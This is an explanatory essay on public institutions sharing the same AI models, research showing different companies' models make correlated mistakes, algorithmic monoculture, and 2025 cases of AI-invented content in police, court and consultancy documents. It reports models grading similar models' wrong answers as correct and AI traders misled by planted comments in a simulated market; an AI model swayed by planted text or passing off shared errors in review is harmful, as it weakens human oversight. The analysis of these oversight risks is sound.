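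The biggest rollout is in the health service, which is more a part of the state's administration than a check on it. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff, with completion expected by October 2026. Hospital trusts typically start with around 2,000 licenses each. Some of the listed tasks produce the kind of official records that an inquiry into a hospital would start from, such as board papers, meeting minutes and letters to patients.

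Among the police, at least one force has used Copilot. West Midlands Police took from it a football match that had never been played.

In the press, the BBC was also training teams to use Copilot and other suppliers' tools when IBC, a broadcasting trade outlet, reported on the BBC's AI guidance. The BBC was developing its own language models as well, which could make it less dependent on Microsoft than a smaller newsroom would be.

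Newsquest, a British publisher of local newspapers, and USA TODAY's network in the United States use a Copilot agent to draft requests for public records. According to Microsoft's *USA TODAY brings AI into real newsroom workflows*, a reporter starts with a question that needs evidence, the agent turns it into a formal request and helps direct it to the right agency, and the reporter edits the text before sending it. An editor at The Palm Beach Post said that writing such a letter could take an hour. Newsquest's head of AI counted five or six front-page stories that came from requests made with the agent.

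This is Microsoft's account of a customer, so it focuses on what went well. Still, it is a case of AI making a check stronger. Local papers have few reporters, who can't expose anything through requests they don't have time to write.

One product can be used at every stage of a dispute. Suppose a Newsquest reporter uses Copilot to write a request to the Ministry of Justice for records about a prison. A civil servant uses Copilot to summarize possibly relevant emails, and the summary leaves out an important one. The ministry says it has nothing more to release. The reporter complains, and the case reaches a tribunal, where a judge uses Copilot to summarize the file. Each institution has Copilot or could have it. No such case has come to light, and the judiciary's rules would still require the judge to read the documents.

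### What a shared product has in common

Using Copilot doesn't give two institutions access to each other's files. Each has its own accounts, and the assistant draws on documents that the user already has permission to open, so a judge's draft doesn't turn up in a police officer's search. In its July notice, Microsoft also promised customers that their prompts and responses would keep the same data protection when OpenAI's servers handled them.

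Their instructions can differ as well. A model receives each request along with written instructions from the tool's builder and any documents the tool has looked up. Newsquest and USA TODAY can point the records agent to their own internal guidance. Axon offers police agencies their own drafting rules, though these pass through Axon first. Its software derives the rules by comparing an agency's AI drafts with the reports its officers finally filed. According to an Axon document, the rules cover style and formatting, not content, and Axon may review them before the agency sees them.

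The underlying trained model is the same for everyone who uses the same version. If it tends to misread a certain kind of sentence, a private account or separate file store won't prevent the mistake. Careful instructions sometimes can, but only if the person writing them knows about the weakness. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests also comes largely from its training, and it affects a newsroom and a ministry alike unless their tools have different settings. An outage at the supplier can stop work at both.

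Sharing is easiest to see when a model is updated. On July 24, otherwise unrelated organizations that subscribed to Copilot all got a new source of answers, unless an administrator had acted during the previous two weeks. A court that had tested Copilot in June would have had to test it again. Updates can also help everyone at once, since a correction to the model reaches all its users without each of them having to find the fault. An institution that waits a month before accepting a new model gives others time to discover problems with it, but lives with the old model's problems for longer.

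Copilot sometimes uses more than one model. Microsoft promotes a feature for journalists that compares two models' answers to the same question, and another in which a second model reviews the first one's research. These features could catch some errors, depending on how different the two models are. Microsoft warns that certain features may be unavailable if an organization keeps Anthropic's models switched off, which is the default in Britain.

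A shared model can make two institutions miss the same abuse only if both use it on evidence of that abuse, for a task where its answer matters. If a judge has Copilot tidy up a speech and a reporter has it write a records request, there is little risk of a shared mistake. The risk is greater if both ask it to summarize the same 400-page report and neither reads the original.

### Access and actual use

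Licenses show who could use a tool. How often people use it, and for what, is much harder to learn.

GenAI.mil had 1.7 million unique users out of more than 3 million personnel by the end of August 2026, after nine months, according to MeriTalk. That count doesn't distinguish people who logged in once from people who work with the tool all day. Part of the total reflects orders from leadership. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and start using AI immediately, in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026). One official told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another said they get as much done in 20 minutes at home with Claude as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil had no access to email and didn't let them build agents.

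In the UK, 56% of journalists use AI for work at least once a week, according to a Reuters Institute figure that Microsoft cites. Research, editing, translation and brainstorming are among the most common uses. The figure covers all kinds of AI tools, so it doesn't show how many of those journalists use Copilot or other products that run on OpenAI's models. Brainstorming a headline also matters less to a newspaper's role as a check on power than deciding which leaked documents to examine closely.

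The two ministerial answers cover British judges' access to the tool and one batch of licenses, but don't include figures on use. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) accepts AI for summarizing long texts, preparing presentations and handling email. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, and for legal research unless the judge can verify the results independently. Judges must check the accuracy of anything they rely on and always read the underlying documents.

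If judges follow this guidance, the tool has little direct influence on how they decide cases. Summaries are the most likely exception, because a judge with a thousand pages to read will often start with the summary, and it may affect what the judge looks for in the rest. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether this had happened, because under the same guidance, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment.

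## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

A court that doesn't want to depend on the same model as the ministry it oversees could buy from a different company. This helps only to the extent that the two companies' models fail on different cases. Researchers comparing models from different companies have mostly found that their errors overlap much more than chance would predict, and several found the most overlap among the most capable models. They have measured this on exam questions, forecasts and simulated trades, and much less on work like a judge's or an editor's.

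### Why separately built models might err alike

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the same public websites, so an error or omission common to many sites can end up in every company's model. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan". ChatGPT described the sled but left out a regional meaning, a stocking cap. People who seldom write online contribute little to the training text, so a competitor's model may well leave out the same meaning.

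Most language models also share a basic design, the transformer, and go through similar post-training, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests that this may give different companies' models similar habits, including similar levels of confidence.

A developer can also train a model on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation. This can cheaply copy a stronger model's abilities, but it can copy mistakes too. Ghanem gives distillation and shared base models as reasons to treat a vendor's name as weak evidence of independence. Buyers may be unable to find out about such a link. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a Google model and a model from the company Writer both got an exam question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 99.87% of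 the time. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the component-sharing hypothesis, which predicts that when decision-makers use systems with common components, such as training data or a foundation model, more people will get a bad result from every one of those systems. To test this, the paper divides the share of people whom all the systems failed by the share expected if failures were independent. A score of 3 means that the number of people failed by every system was three times the number expected under independence.

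The prediction mostly held for training data. The researchers trained simple classifiers on credit and census records, giving them either the same people's records or different records from the same source. Using the same records usually increased the number of people whom all the classifiers got wrong, while average error rates hardly changed.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. On photographs of faces, classifiers built on the same foundation model shared fewer failures than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Adding a small classifier to an unchanged foundation model led to more shared failures than retraining the whole model. The models were small by today's standards, but the results are a reason not to assume that every product built on Qwen or GPT inherits all of that model's failures.

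### How often models agree on a wrong answer

Kim and colleagues used published results from two leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models answering 14,042 questions, and the one from the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 349 models answering 12,032. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option.

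When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average pair matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picks. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than random picks would.

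Coming from the same company modestly increased a pair's agreement, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. On Helm, accuracy had a bigger effect than sharing a company. In the researchers' regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points.

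People who write exams try to make some wrong answers tempting, so random picks are a low baseline for comparison. Suppose that 60% of the models that miss a question choose one tempting option and 20% choose each of the other two, with no connection between the models. Two of them would then choose the same wrong answer 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44% of the time. Some of the gap between 33% and 60% on Helm is therefore probably due to the questions, much like the hard cases in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Changing suppliers may not remove shared mistakes that come from the questions.

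The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models both get the same question wrong. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a search was lawful, only that rate matters, because two wrong answers always match.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes account of both:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

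If two models each answered 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway from chance to complete agreement, and their similarity is 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a near-tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

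Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning, a common form of post-training, which fits the suggestion that post-training makes models more alike.

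Models that make more similar mistakes don't necessarily fail together more often, because better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose that two older models each err on 20% of cases, independently, so that both are wrong on 4% of cases. If two newer models each err on 4% of cases, and always on the same ones, both are still wrong on only 4%. But the second model, which used to catch four out of five of the first model's errors, now catches none.

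Models also grade similar models too generously. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade dozens of models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen's 41%. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency on Helm, and it was strongest between models from the same company. A grader that would have made the same mistake marks it as correct, so a model is poorly suited to reviewing another institution's work if that institution uses a similar model.

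### Forecasts, fact-checks and trades

Some newer experiments are closer to what intelligence analysts and journalists do. Spiro put 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about whether some event would happen by a certain date, to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and all three tended to overestimate how likely the event was. An analyst who checked one model's forecast against another's would often have found a similar overestimate.

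Spiro compares the correlation between the models' errors with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but the models' figure is probably too high. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered "50%" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to the site's human forecasters, who were much more accurate than the models.

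*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small models made rough numerical estimates, different models' errors correlated at 0.59. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than the rest. Averaging n equally good estimates whose errors have correlation ρ (rho) is as accurate as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 models is therefore only as accurate as averaging about 1.65 independent ones.

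Model family was also a poor guide to shared errors in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), where models judged claims against a fixed set of evidence. The larger of two Qwen models made errors more similar to those of Gemma, a Google model, than to those of the smaller Qwen model. Replacing a judge model with a two-stage process raised accuracy by 10 points when the judge's errors overlapped least with those of the process, and by 3 points when they overlapped most. The useful difference came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that tended to give one. The experiment compared only six setups and two judges, so its results are suggestive at best.

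Correcting grammar is similar to a copy editor's work. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) compared versions of GPT-4o and Llama trained for this task and found that 54 types of error ranked almost the same in difficulty for both (a rank correlation of 0.947). The two could still have missed different sentences within each type, but combining several models did not significantly improve on the best one.

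*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as financial traders in 64 market situations. It split each model's trades into a part that corrected the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a part that reflected everything else, such as reactions to recent trends or analysts' opinions. Across many traders, these other reactions cancel out if they are unrelated, but push the price in the same direction if they are correlated.

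The models' mistakes were correlated, and more so between more capable models. Having the same provider made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence because only about three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. The seven models came from four companies, with at most two from each. The researchers also calculated that averaging over any number of such models would remove only about half of the unwanted variation, because the shared part remains, as in the beta-factor model.

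Ross and colleagues then put the models into a simulated market. With accurate information, more AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. In another version, every trader received eight comments per round, all claiming that the value signal was 25–30% too high and telling traders to use a lower figure. When AI traders made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of a market of random traders. This was true of all three models tested, two from Anthropic and one from Google. Each market contained only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed market would behave. The models may also have been following the instruction to use a lower figure rather than believing the claim behind it. If models from different companies share this weakness, a planted report could mislead a ministry's model and a newspaper's model at once, even if the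 models came from different companies.

Using different models can still be a useful safeguard. In the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the best pair of models kept far more of the benefit of redundancy than a single model used five times. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) illustrates how a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% can correctly answer a question that a group averaging 81% gets wrong, because nearly all the GPT models in the stronger group make the same error. An institution that wants a real second opinion has to compare the models' errors on its own kind of work. Ghanem adds that it should repeat the comparison whenever one of the models is updated.

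### When everyone adopts the better algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own reviewers or with a more accurate algorithm available to both firms. Under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that both firms choose it, yet together they hire worse people than if both had kept their reviewers.

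Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A firm's reviewers rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they miss her only when it ranks her last, so one of them hires her 85% of the time. If both use their own reviewers, the first firm passes her over 40% of the time. The second firm then chooses independently between her and one ordinary candidate, and picks her 70% of the time. That 70% is the 60% of cases in which its reviewers rank her first, plus half of the 20% in which they rank her second, since half the time the person above her has already been hired. Both firms therefore miss her 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the time, and one of them hires her the other 88%.

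Each firm nevertheless has good reason to use the algorithm, as its own chances of hiring her show:

| | Competitor uses reviewers | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses reviewers | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm improves its chances by choosing the algorithm, whatever its competitor does. But if both firms choose it, each has a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it could have had.

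The loss is small here, as it was in Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculations. In one calculation with three firms, the average quality of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551, and in another the loss was about 4%. The loss also depends on the algorithm being only slightly better. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding candidate last just 10% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it. For some patterns of ranking error, sharing makes no difference or helps.

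### A defense of monoculture

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since gone through the main objections to monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mostly using hiring as their example, and concluded that it is less of a problem than people have supposed.

The best-known objection to algorithmic monoculture is that if every employer used the same algorithm, the same people would be shut out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Someone who comes second at one firm is first in line at the next, because the first firm has hired the person ranked above her. A single algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude a whole social group. Several algorithms could together do the same, even if none ranks the group last, and which danger is greater depends on assumptions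 about the algorithms. A single algorithm at least makes discrimination easier to find and correct.

They also reject two objections about people's control over their own prospects. The first is that a single algorithm gives applicants no way to do better by trying harder. They reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that a variety of algorithms favors people with the time and money to apply everywhere. The second is that a single algorithm is easier to game. They reply that applicants can also game an individual firm's algorithm when firms use different ones, and that an algorithm that averages several assessments is harder to fool.

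Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. They grant that several independent assessments of a candidate contain more information than one assessment of the same quality, but doubt that this matters much in practice. Human recruiters don't err independently either, since many of them favor attractive candidates and mark down those with foreign accents. A firm can also profit by finding good people whom the common algorithm overlooks. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that when firms choose their methods freely, total quality never falls below half of what was possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk in the hiring markets it models.

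One of the paper's replies is that everyone could share an ensemble, a single system that averages many separate assessments. In its simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. The paper acknowledges that building an ensemble may be impractical, because someone still has to produce the separate assessments.

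The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that a shared system can limit exploration. If it drops a good option after an unlucky start, nobody tries that option again or learns that it was good. They prove that, over a long enough period, groups that learn separately are more likely to identify the better of two options. But they note that real platforms deliberately experiment, and that some firms have to hire lower-ranked candidates and so learn about them anyway.

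### From hiring to oversight

Much of this defense relies on features of hiring that oversight lacks. Hedden and Raghavan leave criminal justice to future work, and they point out that film awards differ from jobs because every jury can choose the same actor. With awards, a shared ranking would exclude more people.

Institutions don't have a set number of abuses of power to expose, the way firms have a set number of vacancies to fill. A good candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, but when a newspaper's AI tool marks a leaked contract as unimportant, no court is obliged to take up the matter instead. If the auditor's and the prosecutor's tools also mark it as unimportant, the contract can go uninvestigated.

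The reply about market forces applies to some institutions but not others. A newspaper gains readers by finding what its competitors missed, so it has a reason to look for what the shared tool misses, while a judge or an auditor earns nothing extra for doing so. The arithmetic of Kleinberg and Raghavan's example with firms also applies to newspapers. If two newsrooms each have time to investigate one of three tips, they may find the important one more often by using two mediocre but separate judgments than by both relying on the same good one.

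Using an ensemble of models is harder to defend for institutions than for firms. An ensemble might well make fewer honest errors than any single tool, but courts and newspapers may have to restrain whoever runs it. Institutions are also less likely to discover what the tools miss. A shortage of good candidates can force a firm to consider applicants ranked low, but nothing similar forces institutions to look at low-ranked cases. If the tools overlook some type of fraud, nobody investigates it, and the lack of investigations then looks like evidence that the tools were right.

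The defenders are right that judges, officials and reporters already make the same mistakes as one another, so the overlap in AI models' errors should be compared with the overlap in theirs, not with perfect independence. Most of the experiments lack this comparison.

Sameness within one institution is also less worrying than sameness between institutions, because a newspaper that makes the same mistakes as the courts might not notice when the courts are consistently wrong. Within the courts, people expect like cases to be treated alike, so an AI tool that made sentencing more consistent from one city to the next could be an improvement. Corbo applies Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument to the courts and warns that a single system could overlook extenuating circumstances and set bad precedents, but does not measure either effect.

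### What benchmarks can't show

A benchmark needs an answer key, and the most important judgments in these institutions don't have one. Researchers can count how often two models choose the same wrong option in an exam on constitutional law. It is much harder to count how often two models leave the same awkward fact out of a summary, because someone first has to decide which facts belonged in it. When an editor decides which of 40 documents a reporter should spend a week on, there is no correct answer to compare the decision with.

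Even when questions have an answer key, multiple-choice scores can give a false picture of reliability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions checked by legal experts. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right. When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the legal provisions they cited were the right ones. The multiple-choice test ranked the models well but did not show how far a lawyer could trust them. Assuming that a 60% overlap on exam questions also holds for written legal advice would be just as risky. The overlap could be smaller in written answers, or two models could leave out the same exception.

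Manrique and colleagues also tested the models without internet access or other tools, whereas the products that lawyers buy look up statutes and judgments before answering. Two models that make the same error could both correct it by looking up the statute. But if they share a database that lacks a recent amendment, both may get the law wrong where they would otherwise have disagreed.

Intelligence analysts also face people who are trying to deceive them. Questions on forecasting sites, by contrast, will have public answers, and nobody designs them to exploit a particular model's weaknesses. An opponent who can buy access to the same models as the analyst can test versions of a false story on all of them and release the one that the most models rate as true.

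## When one institution's AI tool errs, does the next institution catch it?

Tests that measure how often two models share a mistake can't show whether the people who receive a document containing one will notice it. Several cases from 2025 give some evidence. In each, an AI tool invented something, people whose job included checking it failed to catch it, and someone else eventually did. The best documented case concerns a football match in Birmingham.

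### The match that West Ham never played

The Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa on November 6, 2025, and West Midlands Police had to assess the risk of letting Maccabi fans attend. The home secretary later explained the process to Parliament: the police made a recommendation to a safety advisory group of local officials, the group advised the city council, and the council decided whether the fans could attend (Hansard, 2026).

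The force wanted to know when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The national football policing database held nothing on such a visit, which suggested that nothing notable had happened at one, since police file reports there when something does. But a search with Microsoft Copilot produced a match against West Ham United on November 9, 2023, that never took place.

The safety advisory group first advised excluding the fans before it heard about the invented match, although many accounts say the invention led to the ban. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the police inspectorate's report to the home secretary, found that the group gave this advice on October 16, after spoken briefings that didn't mention the match. The match reached the group in a written report for its October 24 meeting, when it was supposed to consider the question afresh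 after public criticism, and the ban stayed in place.

Other AI output may have come early enough to affect the fan ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the MPs who oversee policing, found that some key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam also came from Copilot. A police letter of October 10 already contained some AI-derived information. The letter said people had been thrown into a river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The committee doesn't say which of the letter's claims came from Copilot.

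People also introduced errors. The written report said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure the chief constable later called a professional assumption. Dutch police put the number at 1,200. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report and concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment, so the report would have been unreliable even if no one had used Copilot.

Several layers of review failed. Some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare the report. The advisory group asked for a clearer rationale but, in the committee's view, didn't challenge what it received, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record. The elected commissioner who holds the force to account told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, even though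 he quoted at length, at the same hearing, from a Dutch report that contradicted that intelligence.

The press was the first to challenge the written report. After somebody leaked it, The Sunday Times took the report's claims about Amsterdam to the Dutch police, who disputed them. MPs questioned the policing minister the next day, according to Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv FC* (2025), and she said she had written to the chief constable for answers.

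The earliest public challenge to the supposed West Ham match seems to have come a week later, on December 1, from Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism. He told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day in question, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). He had been to Maccabi's last match in Britain, which was at Chelsea. He also pointed out that the Metropolitan Police would have had a report on any match in London, so a phone call to them could have exposed the error.

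### Finding out that Copilot was the source

One well-informed witness exposed the false match, but it took another six weeks to establish where it had come from. Chief Constable Craig Guildford told the December hearing that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had done an AI search. The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reported that Nick Timothy, an MP, then ran the passage through five AI-detection tools, all of which flagged it. The force replied that someone had done a simple internet search without AI. Detection tools sometimes flag human writing, so Timothy had grounds for suspicion but no proof.

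On January 6, 2026, Guildford told MPs "We do not use AI" and said that an officer had googled the match, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). But the inspectors were interviewing the people involved, and one told them that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter of January 12. He wrote that he had learned of Copilot's role while preparing material for the inspectorate, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* (2026).

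The committee concluded that Guildford hadn't intentionally misled it. But it understood that by January 6 staff had already told others in the force that AI had been used, and it criticized him for not finding out. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorized.

Guildford has since left the force. The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), said in an update on August 26 that it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog stressed that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

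### Court orders, a reading list and a consultant's report

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals's opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey against the drug company CorMedix contained invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programs in public schools named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley in letters that an intern had used ChatGPT for Neals's opinion and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, for Wingate's order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

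The losing side caught the errors in both cases. CorMedix's lawyers compared the opinion with the decisions it cited, and the Mississippi attorney general's office compared the order with the case record. Both teams had the original documents, the training to read them and a strong reason to look for faults.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer both carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them didn't exist, though the list attributed them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. A freelance writer had compiled the list with AI and hadn't checked it. King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, distributed the supplement, and neither newspaper caught the problem before printing. Readers noticed it and posted about it online. This is the clearest common-cause failure of all these cases, since one faulty product reached two newsrooms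 at once. The coupling factor was the syndicated supplement, a format newspapers used long before AI.

Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review an automated system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in mid-2025 with references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, spotted a book attributed to a colleague whose work he knew. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. Deloitte issued a corrected version and gave up part of its fee.

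The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o through a tool that the department licensed and hosted. Nothing suggests that officials used the same tool to check the draft, but if they had, the model that helped write the report would also have reviewed it.

### What the people who caught the errors relied on

| Case | Who produced the error | Who let it through | Who caught it | By what means |
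|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | Police staff using Copilot | Police commanders, the advisory group | Lord Mann | Personal knowledge and match results |
| Neals's opinion | An intern using ChatGPT | The judge's chambers | Lawyers for the losing side | The cited decisions |
| Wingate's order | A law clerk using Perplexity | The judge's chambers | The state attorney general's office | The case record and the law |
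| Reading list | A freelancer using AI | The syndicator, two newspapers | Readers | Probably knowledge of the authors and a quick search |
| Deloitte report | Consultants using GPT-4o | Deloitte, the department | An academic | Knowledge of the field |

The next institution often failed to catch the error. The advisory group accepted the police report, the newspapers printed the supplement and the department published Deloitte's work. The people who caught those errors had no part in approving the documents. The first outside readers found the problem only in the court cases, where the legal system gives one of those readers a reason to challenge the document.

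As far as the public record shows, people found the original error by using primary sources or what they already knew, not by asking a different AI model. AI detectors correctly pointed to the origin of the West Ham passage, but the inspectors confirmed it by questioning staff.

An AI tool that looked up match results or searched a library catalog could still have caught an invented match or book in seconds, even if it ran on the same model that made the error.

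### A chain of summaries

Checking the original recording can stop an error in a police document from spreading to other institutions, but AI summaries could make people less likely to check. Suppose a witness says, "I think it was him, but it was dark," and an AI-drafted police report records only that the witness identified the suspect. If the prosecutor, the judge and a reporter each work from an AI summary of the previous document, all the documents will omit the witness's doubt, and readers may mistake their agreement for corroboration.

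Using a different company's model at each stage would help little, even if the models' errors never overlapped, because the later models don't receive the recording.

A small drop in how often people go back to the recording can greatly reduce the chance that anyone hears it. If the prosecutor, the judge and the reporter each play the recording in one case out of five, independently of one another, at least one will hear it in 49% of cases (1 − 0.8³). If good summaries lead each to play it in only one case out of 20, the figure falls to 14%. In a real trial, the defendant and the defense lawyer also have reason to play it, so the chain is less dangerous when the defense has time and money.

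Reading summaries could also, more slowly, erode the personal knowledge that helps people catch errors. Rudge recognized a false title because he knew his colleague's work. A lawyer who has mostly read summaries of judgments may be less likely to notice a wrong quotation. This is an inference, and none of the cases tests it.

No public case appears to show AI summaries at every stage from police to press. In the West Midlands, people carried the errors from one document to the next. An officer told inspectors that the force had based its main messages for the media on the faulty report, so some of the errors reached the public too.

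OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology*, a later entry in a monitor of AI incidents, is a small example of a machine summary changing the facts. According to the entry, which is labelled "AI generated", police used Copilot to draft the report, and its false information led to the ban. But the inspectors had described a search, not drafting, and the group had first advised the ban before the report existed. Conventional reporting can also go wrong. *Computing* wrote that the match took place behind closed doors, although MPs had heard in November that Timothy attended.

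### The errors nobody caught

All these cases are public because somebody noticed the error, so they can't show what share of AI errors institutions catch. The OECD's monitor collects its incidents from news reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1400*, so it misses errors that never become news. Manning (2026), in *Why banning of Maccabi fans raises questions about police integrity*, argues that the truth about the police report would never have emerged without determined journalists and hard questions from MPs.

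They probably also give a distorted picture of what the errors are like. An invented book or match is easy to disprove by looking it up. But when a summary leaves out the one email that mattered, the reader has nothing false to look up and no reason to suspect a gap.

To estimate how many errors remain hidden, researchers can give the same documents to two independent reviewers. Suppose the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 6 of the first reviewer's 20, or 30%, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about 30% of all errors. If 15 errors are about 30% of the total, the total would be about 50. Together the reviewers have found 29, so about 21 remain.

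The method depends on the reviewers working independently. If both use the same AI tool and tend to notice the same things, they might have 12 errors in common. The same calculation then gives an estimated total of 25 errors, of which they have found 23. An auditor would conclude that only two errors remained, when 27 actually remained.

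## What happens when agencies share one data platform?

Two reviewers who use the same AI tool may overlook the same errors, but officials who share no AI tool can also make the same mistake if they all see the same wrong record. This can happen when governments adopt data-fusion platforms, software that joins records from many databases into one searchable picture of people, places and events. For example, the New York Police Department has a platform, developed with Microsoft, that draws on arrests, complaints, emergency calls and at least two billion license-plate readings.

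### How a platform decides who is who

A platform first copies each agency's records or connects to them where they are. It then works out which records describe the same person, because one agency may have a "Katherine Jones" and another a "Kate Jones" with the day and month of her birth swapped. The software compares names, birth dates, addresses and document numbers, and joins two records if they are similar enough. A stricter rule more often leaves one person's records separate, so a warning in one of them may go unnoticed, but a looser rule more often joins the records of different people.

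Even a rule that almost never fails can merge the records of many strangers, because a large database contains many pairs of people. Suppose the software joins any two records with the same full name and date of birth. If two randomly chosen people share a name once in 100,000 comparisons and a birth date once in 20,000, they share both about once in 2 billion. But 10 million people form about 50 trillion pairs, so about 25,000 pairs of strangers would match. People from communities with few surnames would be more likely to be matched with a stranger.

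The platform also sorts the records into a common set of categories. If a police force records arrests and convictions separately but the platform has only "criminal record", nobody who searches it can tell the two apart. Administrators set permissions for who can see what, and the software logs each search. These controls help against snooping, but they don't reveal when two people's records have been wrongly merged, because an authorized official who opens the wrong person's history for a proper reason leaves a normal entry in the log.

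### One false merge on three screens

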